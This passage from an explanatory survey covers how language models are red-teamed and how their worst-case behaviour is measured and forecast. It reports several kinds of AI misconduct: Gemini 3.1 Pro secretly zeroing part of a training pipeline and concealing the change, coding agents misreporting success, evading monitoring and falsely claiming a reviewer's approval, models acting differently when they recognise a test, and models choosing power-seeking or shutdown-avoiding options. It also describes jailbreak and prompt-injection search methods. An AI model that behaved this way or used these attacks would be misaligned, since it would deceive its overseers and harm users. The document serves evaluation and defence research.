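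Those models are now several generations old. The closest later test is OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). It covers attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, early reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The attacker tried to make them answer arithmetic questions with 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. As the models did more reasoning, the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero. The models' instructions helped by telling them to ignore the part of the prompt that the attacker controlled. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports a similar benefit for smaller open models, but finds that more reasoning makes them less robust if the attacker can read it.

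Newer models still abandon correct answers when challenged, though some do so rarely. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, asked nine reasoning models 700 factual multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they sent eight scripted challenges in random order, such as asking if it was sure or proposing a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 abandoned its correct answer at least once on 33 of 578 questions, and Claude 4.5 did so on 347 of 664. All the reasoning models except Claude 4.5 were more consistent than the older GPT-4o.

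False premises also mislead models in harder mathematics. GPT-5 wrote "proofs" of false statements in 28.5% of cases in *BrokenMath* (2025). *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted false assertions in models' reasoning, which an ordinary user can't do. Accuracy fell by only 3% on average, but by 17% for the small Llama 3.1 8B.

None of these studies repeats the 2023 search on a newer model, and most use fixed wordings, so they cannot show how much the worst case has improved. Wording can change the results a lot. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measures sycophancy, the tendency to defer to a user's mistaken view, on questions about images. GPT-5.4-Mini's rate ranged from 18% to 79% across five ways of framing the user's view in a single message. A tester who tried only the least effective framing would have reported less than a quarter of the highest rate.

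### Retesting published defences

The main evidence that weak searches mislead comes from Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, who retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material, such as an email or a web page, that a model reads while working for someone else. Three of the defences rely on specially written prompts, three on extra training, four on filters, and two on checks that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

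Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. They had used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose searches with small budgets that were not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues chose the kind of search that seemed most promising for each defence and gave it ample computing power. Their attack success rate exceeded 90% against most of the defences. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the reported attack success rate was 2% with a fixed attack and 96% with the adaptive search. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed on all the harmful requests in the test.

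Seven of the defences can be added to different models. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against them on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. "Fixed" is one of the benchmark's standard attacks, and "search" is the method that keeps a pool of past attempts.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
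| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search found attacks that succeeded in three-quarters of cases. PIGuard held up best with Gemini, but Gemini then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence.

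These lower bounds hold for a well-informed attacker. The search against the filters received their confidence scores, which a real attacker may not see. Knowledge of the defence also helped against MELON, which runs the model a second time with a different instruction and compares the two runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases with no information about MELON and in 95% with a full description of it.

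Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In all 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because many people worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The contest therefore shows that the search missed attacks that people could find, but not that a typical expert beats it.

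### Better searches in 2026

A weak search can also rank two defences in the wrong order. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) compared two ways of training a model to ignore prompt injections. The first trains it to give the same output with and without the injected text, and the second to have the same internal activations. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against the first method and 29.6% against the second. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning reversed the order, succeeding 57.4% of the time against the first and 37.0% against the second. The fixed and adaptive tests used different tasks, which may explain part of the reversal.

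*Claudini* uses AI agents to automate the design of the search. The agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.6, received over 30 published attack programs and their results, then wrote new programs, tested them and used the results to write better ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 test queries about weapons of mass destruction, the best earlier program had a success rate of 47.5%. Two independent runs of the agents produced programs that reached 75% and 80% with the same amount of computation per attack.

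The agents also developed programs on three small, unrelated models, using random target words. One of these programs succeeded in every test against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign. The best earlier program, after automatic tuning, had succeeded in 82%. All of these programs require access to the model's weights. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning known methods, and new ideas were rare.

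An evaluator who ran every published program in the library against the OpenAI classifier would have reported a worst case of 47.5%, when the true figure was at least 80%. As agents get better at this kind of research, a bound from any fixed set of attack programs is likely to go out of date sooner.

### When the grader is wrong

Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand, but most studies use an automated grader, whose mistakes distort the success rate. Two numbers describe these mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags. If the grader flags a share R of all answers, the true share of harmful answers is

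T = R × precision / recall

because R × precision and T × recall both equal the share of answers that are harmful and flagged.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four graders on 596 answers that people had already labelled, about 45% of them as harmful. The HarmBench classifier, which was trained for this task, had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three small general-purpose chat models had similar or better precision, but their recall ranged from 0.65 down to 0.06. Based on Gao's figures, the measured success rate for the same answers would be 53% with the classifier and 36%, 8% and 3% with the three chat models. Gao did not tune the chat models' instructions, which may explain some of their misses.

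Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision. For the classifier, this gives 44%, which is close to the truth. For a grader with low recall, the correction makes the error worse. Precision also depends on how many of the answers are harmful, so precision measured on one test may not apply to another. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. If it made errors at that rate on a model that never complied, it would report an ASR of about 16% with a precision of zero.

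Attacks can make grading harder because they often produce odd or garbled answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people check 6,642 answers that one automated grader had flagged as harmful after various attacks, and they rated only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced subset, four other automated graders did little better than chance, partly because the sample leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to grade. The result therefore understates their accuracy on ordinary test results. In one comparison, an attack based on repeated random sampling looked like the best of the group but came last after correction for false positives.

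The choice of grader can also change which model looks weaker. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based grader, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT grader. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defence uses the evaluator's own grader as its filter. The defence would block every answer the grader flags as unsafe and get a perfect score, however many harmful answers the grader misses.

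If a grader misses some harmful answers (false negatives), the lower bound is looser but still valid. But if it counts useless answers as successes (false positives), it can push the reported figure above the true worst case, so the figure is no longer a lower bound. When the claim is about the single worst prompt, this is easy to fix by having an expert check the best few successes.

### Jailbreaks that make the answer worse

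Even a real success may be less harmful than it looks, because a jailbreak can degrade the answer. This is difficult to measure with, say, bomb instructions, since few people can tell good ones from bad. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round the problem by making Llama 3.1 models refuse mathematics and biology questions, either through the system prompt or through extra training. They then jailbroke these models and compared their accuracy with that of the original:

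jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, reduced accuracy very little when only the questions that the jailbroken model answered were counted. PAIR was good at getting the model to answer, but it reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%. An evaluator who counted every non-refusal as a full success would therefore have greatly overstated what PAIR obtained.

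Jailbreaks seem to reduce accuracy less as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning set to the maximum, lost 7.7%. One reason is that many of the jailbreaks put the question in a cipher, which the weaker models often failed to decode.

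Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that need reasoning than on questions that need recall. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 12.0% on a set that mostly tests biology knowledge. In a preliminary experiment with a longer, multi-step task, the average loss was 40% for a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6. But these are averages over many jailbreaks, and an attacker can choose the one that reduces performance least. A developer of a strong model should not count on jailbreaks to make its answers worse.

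### What a failed search shows

A search that finds nothing gives no upper bound on V(P), because a search with a different method, budget or grader might succeed. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, for example, their automated search failed in nine of the 29 scenarios, and people succeeded in all nine.

If a search regularly breaks similar models but fails on a new one, the new model is probably harder to attack by that method. The failure is much less informative if the search has never worked on any model, or if it was designed before the defence existed. Even in the first case, the failure supports only a claim about how difficult or expensive an attack is, and such claims can be compared only if the searches had equal budgets.

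Rando and colleagues argue that weak searches are only part of the difficulty. Earlier work on adversarial inputs mostly concerned image classifiers. In a typical problem, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and the attack succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. The permitted inputs and the definition of success were both exact, and gradient methods found the worst inputs more reliably than people could. Even so, researchers have not solved that problem in a decade of work.

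Evaluators of language models have none of these advantages. The permitted inputs usually include any text, people disagree about what counts as harmful, and automated searches are unreliable. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of research may bring no meaningful progress. The certificates in the previous section are a partial exception.

Rando and colleagues also discuss opposing views. Some researchers think jailbreaks may in one respect be an easier problem than adversarial images, because a defence only has to prevent certain behaviour in every context, while an image classifier must still give every label when it is correct. Others think a system of safeguards that works most of the time may be secure enough. For scientific work, Rando and colleagues recommend small, formally defined problems on which researchers can measure progress.

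Progress on adversarial arithmetic may not carry over to harmful requests. When Zaremba and colleagues gave their models more time to reason, attacks on arithmetic mostly stopped working. With harmful requests, the attacker often found a wording that left it unclear whether answering would break the rules, and extra reasoning did not reliably help.

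## Ordinary-looking prompts and rare behaviour

The searches described so far accept any text that works, even text no one would type. Developers also need to know how a model responds to people who are not attacking it, such as whether it encourages self-harm when someone in distress asks for advice. Some evaluators therefore search only among naturalistic prompts.

### What the restriction changes

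Let N be the subset of naturalistic prompts in the full set P. V(N) is usually lower than V(P), so a result for N may badly understate what an attacker can do.

In exchange, the evaluator gets prompts that have some chance of turning up in daily use. The expected number of bad answers from one kind of prompt is

number of messages × share of messages of that kind × average elicitation probability

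Suppose a service handles a billion messages a day, one message in a million asks a certain kind of question, and the model answers 2% of those questions badly. Users then receive 20 bad answers a day. A gibberish string with an elicitation probability of 1 adds nothing to this total if nobody sends it.

Any exact wording is rare, however natural it sounds, so we learn little about the middle term from a single bad prompt. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead search for categories of user queries that are broad enough to appear in real deployments but narrow enough to make the model break its character specification, the developer's written description of how it should behave.

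Evaluators also have to decide which prompts count as naturalistic. They often use fluency as a stand-in, measured by the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt. This excludes gibberish, but plenty of fluent text is nothing like an ordinary message.

### Training a model to write the prompts

An investigator agent is a language model trained to write prompts that make a target model produce a chosen behaviour. Training it takes a lot of compute, but once trained it can write prompts for new behaviours of the same kind, whereas GCG starts from scratch for every request.

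Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, begin with the case where the target should produce an exact text y. The investigator sees y and has to write a prompt x that makes y probable. They train it in three steps:

1. Collect a large number of prompts and record the target's answers. Train the investigator on these pairs in reverse, so that it learns to guess the prompt from the answer.
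2. Give the investigator new texts, sample several prompts for each, and calculate how probable the target finds the text after each prompt. Train the investigator to prefer the better prompt of each pair.
3. Repeat step 2 with a penalty on prompts that resemble those from earlier rounds.

Step 1 relies on the fact that getting an answer to a given prompt only requires running the target, which is easier than finding a prompt for a given answer. Without Step 3, the investigator tends to settle on one trick, often telling the target to repeat the text.

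The quantity that training tries to maximise is

average log p(y given x) + β₁ × variety of the prompts + β₂ × average log-probability of the prompts

where the last term rewards fluency and the weights β₁ and β₂ set how much variety and fluency matter. For behaviours that they could only describe in words, Li and colleagues used two stages. One model writes an answer that fits the description, and another writes a prompt likely to produce that answer. Going straight from description to prompt worked much worse.

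The investigator reached an attack success rate of 100% against Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. It wrote 25 prompts per request, and the researchers kept the prompt that made the desired opening of the answer most probable. Their automated grader was known to produce some false positives. In a separate comparison of training stages, the success rate was 42% after step 1 and 98% after step 2.

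Many of these prompts are fluent but not naturalistic. Several are instructions to play a villain who ignores all rules, which a customer with an honest question would not write. The 100% figure is therefore better evidence about V(P) than about V(N).

The same prompts worked on 98% of requests with the larger Llama-3.3 70B, but on at most 28% with GPT-4o and 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even these lower rates may depend heavily on jailbreaks written by people, because the conversations used in step 1 came from real users and may have included some. When Li and colleagues switched to synthetic conversations, the success rate stayed at 100% on Llama-3.1 8B but fell to at most 8% on GPT-4o and to zero on Claude.

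Li and colleagues also report an 85% hallucination rate, again for Llama-3.1 8B. They turned the wrong answers in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, into 3,600 targets. The rate is the share of targets for which the best of 25 prompts got the model to support the misconception, not the share of all its answers that were false. With 75 prompts from three rounds of training, the rate was 93%.

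Some of these prompts are ordinary. The prompt for the myth that red makes bulls angry was a question about which sights and sounds matadors use to provoke the bull. Others are doubtful cases, such as a first-person story about a vampire bite. The model's continuation of that story counted as support for the belief that such bites turn people into vampires. A copy of the target also did the judging. The investigator had already reached 82% after step 1, so most of the result came from prompts that nobody had optimised for success.

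### A bound for behaviour too rare to sample

If a target model shows some behaviour once in 100,000 answers, nearly every prompt the investigator tries will score zero, so training has no signal about which failures came closest. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about the work of the non-profit research lab Transluce, Schwettmann (2025) names this as the main obstacle to finding very rare behaviours.

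Transluce's propensity bound (PRBO) is a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's answers meet criteria written in plain language, according to the lab's summary on *3b1b Talent*, a page where the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown introduces employers. The evaluator samples answers from a second model, called the proposal, which shows the behaviour readily, and then corrects for how unlikely the target model would have been to write them.

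The derivation takes two lines. Fix a prompt, and let s(y) be the score of an answer y, p(y) its probability under the target and q(y) its probability under the proposal. If the proposal can produce every answer that scores above zero, the target's expected score can be rewritten as an average over the proposal's answers:

average of s(y) under p = average of s(y) × p(y)/q(y) under q

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Therefore

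log(average of s(y) under p) ≥ average of [log s(y) + log p(y) − log q(y)] under q

The right-hand side is the propensity bound. It still holds if the proposal misses some of the scoring answers, because leaving them out can only make the right-hand side smaller.

Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, give the reward for a single sampled answer as

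λS + log p(y) − log q(y)

This is the same expression with λS in place of log s(y). In their version, S runs from −100 to 0, so a perfect answer has s = 1. With λ = 1.1, an answer one point short of perfect has s = 0.33, and an answer ten points short has s below 0.00002. The bound therefore applies to something close to the chance of a perfect or nearly perfect answer.

In the following invented case, the target has three possible answers to a prompt.

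| Answer | Score | Probability under the target | Probability under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, wording A | 1 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Harmful, wording B | 1 | 0.003 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0.996 | 0 |

The target's expected score is 0.004. Direct sampling would need about 250 answers to see one success on average. With natural logarithms, the propensity bound is

0.5 × ln(0.001/0.5) + 0.5 × ln(0.003/0.5) = −5.67

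which corresponds to an expected score of 0.0035, a little below the truth. If the proposal wrote wording B three times as often as wording A, as the target does, the bound would be exactly 0.004. If it wrote wording A 90% of the time, the bound would drop to 0.0015, although the target's behaviour would be the same.

The bound is useful for training because it changes smoothly. If a new prompt raises the log-probability of a harmful answer from −60 to −50, the investigator's reward rises by ten points, even though both probabilities are far too small to detect by sampling.

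PRBO is only a lower bound on propensity. If the judge scored the answers correctly and the sample was large enough, a high value means that the target shows the behaviour at least that often on this prompt. A low value is only weak evidence that the behaviour is rare, because the proposal may word its harmful answers in a way that the target never would, while the target gives equally harmful answers in its own words. Even occasional refusals by the proposal can loosen the bound. If the proposal in the example refused 1% of the time, and each refusal counted as S = −100 with λ = 1.1, the bound would fall from 0.0035 to 0.0013.

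The method also needs the target's probability for text that another model wrote. Anyone with the weights can calculate this, but most commercial products do not provide it. The search therefore requires more access than a user has, but a user can still send the prompts it finds.

Transluce trained investigators with PRBO against Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and found, among other things, models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. In Schwettmann's example, the investigator wrote as an anxious and depressed person asking what to do, and Qwen advised the person to injure themselves as a reminder that they were alive.

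### Results on newer models

PRBO has had mixed results on newer models. Burzyński and colleagues used it to search for jailbreaks on two open models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They tried to elicit instructions for making chemical weapons, explosives, illegal drugs and similar materials, and counted an answer only if it met every criterion in a strict rubric.

PRBO did very well when one investigator trained on eight of these behaviours together. On 39 behaviours outside the training set, the investigator's prompts succeeded 60.0% of the time against Gemma and 62.8% against gpt-oss-120b. But PRBO almost always failed when a separate investigator trained on each of several difficult behaviours. Often the investigator still refused to write the prompts at the end of training.

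Burzyński and colleagues propose a method called Curriculum of Models, which starts with a copy of the target whose refusals they have suppressed. Whenever the investigator does well enough, they restore some of the refusals, until the investigator faces the original model. The method had a higher average success rate than PRBO in all twelve single-behaviour tests, though in some it hardly ever succeeded.

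For one explosive, its prompts worked on gpt-oss-120b 61% of the time. An average over prompts cannot exceed the maximum, so V(P) for that behaviour is at least about 0.61. The researchers had chosen this behaviour because 5,120 earlier attempts, using prompts from an investigator with no practice against the target, had all failed.

PRBO was also very sensitive to its settings. For one nerve agent, Burzyński and colleagues tried 17 combinations of λ and other options. One reached a success rate of 20%, another reached 0.8%, and 15 found nothing. A tester who had used only one of those 15 could easily have concluded that the model was robust, when in fact the search was badly tuned.

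These are jailbreaks for someone who wants a weapon or a drug. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent search relevant to ordinary users in *WeirdChat*, also from Transluce. They looked for single user messages that trigger unexpected behaviour in six open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3 Ultra. One of their searches used the models' internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour, and another generated and tested prompts in large numbers.

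They found over 1,300 patterns. A user who asked how to clean grout, and mentioned being tired and dirty after three hours of scrubbing, received a sexual proposition from a model called Inkling. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about an ethical dilemma in Russian. Worse, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B told a seriously ill person worried about the cost of their care that suicide would be an act of love for their family. The answer also gave a crisis line number.

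After finding each pattern, Chowdhury and colleagues sampled many new answers to estimate its rate. A search through thousands of prompts will pick up some that succeeded by luck, so counting only the original successes would overstate their rates. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of the new answers and others in nearly all of them.

The searches also exploited gaps in the judge's instructions. An early version of the self-harm judge, for example, counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. The researchers had people review what the searches found and revised the instructions until the judge's verdicts consistently matched the reviewers'.

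A stronger search can also change conclusions about ordinary conversations. Bloom, a tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, generates scenarios for a chosen behaviour and reports the share of conversations in which the behaviour scores at least 7 out of 10. Its first benchmarks compared 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and going along with a user's delusions. *BLOOM-WILT* adds one component that revises the tester's conversational strategy between rounds and another that works on the target's output. With both components, it outperformed Bloom in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour and overturned the previous safety rankings. For encouragement of self-harm by the small model Qwen3.5-4B, the average presence of the behaviour rose from 51% to 100%. Because one component acts on the output, the 100% figure may be higher than ordinary sampling would give.

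Evaluators need models with known faults to learn how much a search misses. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models built for this purpose, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users' mistaken views. If a method misses a planted behaviour, then finding nothing in other models is weaker evidence that they have no hidden behaviours.

### Changing the circumstances

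Researchers can also keep a task the same and vary the situation around it to learn what makes misbehaviour more or less common. Such studies measure a model's propensity (what it tends to do) rather than its capability (what it is able to do).

Scale AI's *PropensityBench* (2025) measures a model's tendency to choose harmful actions when it has both safe and dangerous tools. Its simulated tasks cover biosecurity, chemical security, cybersecurity and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself).

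The testers then apply pressure. According to Scale AI, they may restrict the model's access to computing resources and data as it fails, offer it more authority if it succeeds, or threaten to shut it down or replace it. They may also reduce oversight, so that the model seems less likely to get caught. Comparing the model's choices with and without pressure shows whether it is generally willing to use harmful tools or does so only under pressure.

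*Propensity Inference* (2026), by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, measures the effects of 12 features of the environment on how often models act without authorisation. Six of the features are strategic, meaning they bear on what a model could gain or lose by misbehaving. The paper estimates the size of each effect with Bayesian generalised linear models.

For a yes-or-no outcome, such a model usually adds up effects on the log-odds of the behaviour:

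log-odds = baseline + effect of feature 1 + effect of feature 2 + …

Suppose the baseline is −4, a rate of 1.8%, and two features each add 1.5. One feature raises the rate to 7.6%, and both raise it to 27%. If each of 12 features can be present or absent, there are 4,096 possible environments, but the formula needs only 13 numbers. The Bayesian part gives a range of plausible values for each number instead of a single estimate.

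This shortcut works only if the effects add up as assumed. If two features are harmless separately but dangerous together, the formula will miss the worst environment unless the researchers include a term for that combination. An estimated average effect is therefore not an upper bound on the worst case. The highest rate that testers observe does give a lower bound, provided the same situation could arise in deployment.

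Järviniemi and colleagues also guard against circular analysis. If researchers adjust their scenarios until a feature seems to matter, and then measure its effect using those same scenarios, they will tend to find an effect even where none exists. Researchers usually avoid this by choosing the scenarios with one set of data and measuring the effect with another.

### When a model recognises the test

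The main objection to all these methods is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Unlikely coincidences, thinly described companies or conveniently placed temptations can reveal that a scenario is a test. Suppose a model recognises 80% of the scenarios as tests and misbehaves in 0.5% of them, but in 10% of those it takes to be real. The testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 2.4%, but the rate would be 10% in a deployment that never looked like a test.

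For single prompts, the objection weakens the evidence from successful attempts to elicit a behaviour less than the evidence from failed ones. The same text produces the same distribution of answers whether a tester or a customer sends it, so long as the system prompt, settings and model version are also the same. If an ordinary-looking prompt yields harmful advice 5% of the time in testing, it will do so in use. But if a model can recognise test prompts, clean results on them are weaker evidence that it will behave well on real ones.

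With agents, even successes are harder to interpret. In a 2026 case study by Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro was acting as a research agent in an AI lab scenario when it secretly replaced part of a training pipeline with zeros. It let the run appear successful and disclosed the change only when asked directly. In a real lab, an agent would have different files, colleagues and history. It might behave better there if it had treated the scenario as fiction, or worse if it had been on its best behaviour.

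PropensityBench reduces oversight within its scenarios to test how a model reacts to a lower chance of getting caught. But if a model has already concluded that the scenario is invented, telling it that nobody is watching may not change what it believes about its real situation.

One response is to build tests from real usage. For a mental health evaluation in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people seek support from ChatGPT and Claude. Transluce used it to make simulated users more realistic and ran over 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play and creative writing about suicide.

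OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to study how their chat apps differ from the programming interfaces that most evaluators test. Realistic users are of limited help if the tested model has different instructions from the one people use. The evaluation has only about 650 conversations per variant, so a behaviour that occurs in fewer than one conversation in 200 could easily fail to appear.

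Evaluators can avoid simulation by studying records of actual use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It found severe cases of misrepresenting success and of evading monitoring, each in around 2% of sessions. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

Such records give a direct estimate of average behaviour among the users they cover, which no search can provide. They are poor at finding the worst case, because most users never come near it. Something that happens once in 100,000 sessions has only about an 8% chance of appearing in a sample of 8,600. For this reason, Jones and colleagues try to forecast rare behaviour from elicitation probabilities instead of waiting to observe it.

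## Forecasting from small tests to many attempts

A company may test a model on a few thousand prompts and then serve billions. Attackers can also automate their work and try one request thousands of times. Several groups have therefore looked for patterns that would let them predict the results of very many attempts from the results of a few hundred. Such a forecast estimates what a larger test of the same kind would find. It can be too high or too low, and it is not a bound on V(P).

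### Best-of-N sampling

Much of this work concerns the attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). A program randomly changes the letters in one harmful request and sends it to the model, repeating this with different changes until the model complies or N attempts have been made. The attack needs only a user's access, and it doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones.

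The researchers tested the attack on 159 requests from HarmBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in the original wording. The attack succeeded on 41% within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 89% within 10,000 attempts. The researchers checked by hand every answer that their automated grader flagged.

When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time. An ASR@10,000 of 78% therefore does not mean that anyone found prompts with an elicitation probability near 0.78.

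As the number of attempts grew, the success rate roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between models. If the law holds, every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies −log(ASR) by the same factor. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures for 100 and 10,000 attempts imply a factor of about 0.53. If the pattern continued, 100,000 attempts would succeed on about 88% of the requests.

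To test such predictions, Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the success rate after 10,000, or after 7,200 for requests sent as images or speech. The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for the models on which the attack eventually worked best.

These forecasts depend on the attack as much as on the model. With 500 attempts at temperature 1, the altered requests succeeded at least 3.5 times as often as the unaltered ones on three leading models, and their success rate also rose more steeply as attempts increased. A curve fitted to the unaltered requests would have been little use for predicting how often the altered ones succeed.

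### The worst of many prompts

Best-of-N forecasts predict what share of requests will eventually succeed. Jones and colleagues ask how dangerous the worst prompt will be among a very large number of different prompts. They treat the m prompts in a test and the n prompts in a deployment as random draws from the same distribution, with n much larger than m.

They forecast two main kinds of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each prompt once:

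1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ enormously. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 0.00001, the worst-query risk is 0.00001, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

The forecast of worst-query risk has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, calculate the share of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
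4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, read off the score there, and convert it back into a probability.

The score maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so extending the straight line cannot give a probability above 1. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. For one broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a given level falls in a nearly straight line once that level is high enough. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores belong to this class. They use only the ten highest-scoring prompts because the others provide little information about the extremes.

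For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the highest elicitation probability is 10^−4 and the tenth highest is 10^−6. A line through just these two points is enough to show the idea. Going from the top 1% of prompts to the top 0.1% changed log₁₀ p from −6 to −4, which multiplied it by two-thirds. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase does the same:

| Number of prompts | Forecast for the worst one |
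|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Even the worst prompt in this test would produce the behaviour only about once in 10,000 answers. A test with one answer per prompt would almost certainly have missed the behaviour, but the forecast shows a clear risk.

Because the line keeps rising, the forecast approaches 100% for a large enough n. The method therefore cannot represent a model that never exceeds, say, 5% on any prompt.

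### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 prompts for each. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both that had not yet been trained as assistants. To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any answers.

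The forecasts used 100, 500 or 1,000 test prompts to predict risks in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The average error for worst-query risk was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for the baseline (a factor of about 250). The absolute errors were below two percentage points, because the probabilities of a single exact sentence were tiny.

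The forecast is more useful than its average error, a factor of 50, suggests, because the errors varied widely. It was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so some of the other forecasts must have missed by several orders of magnitude. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. That difference should matter most to a developer who wants to avoid false reassurance.

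The forecasts were more accurate where the probabilities were larger. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word for the substance. The average error was 0.17 on the logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.5. For aggregate risk, again with a fixed sentence, forecasts from 1,000 prompts had an average error of 1.3, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

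They also tried the method on misaligned actions. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose options like gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The method's average error on single questions was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. On random sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

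All of these results depend on two assumptions. The first is that attackers do not adapt. An attacker who learns from refusals will send better prompts later, so a forecast based on the early ones will be too low. For example, testing Meta SecAlign with more prompts from the fixed attack might not have shown how well the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues would do.

The other assumption is that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Developers can bring the two closer by drawing test prompts from past usage or a small trial release, but people start using a model for new purposes as it improves. Prompts that a language model writes for a test may also differ from the ones people send.

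Another concern is how far the forecasts must extrapolate. Jones and colleagues checked theirs over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six. Their view that reaching billions of prompts would take only slightly more extrapolation therefore seems too optimistic. In one of their experiments, the forecasts also became more exaggerated as they extrapolated further.

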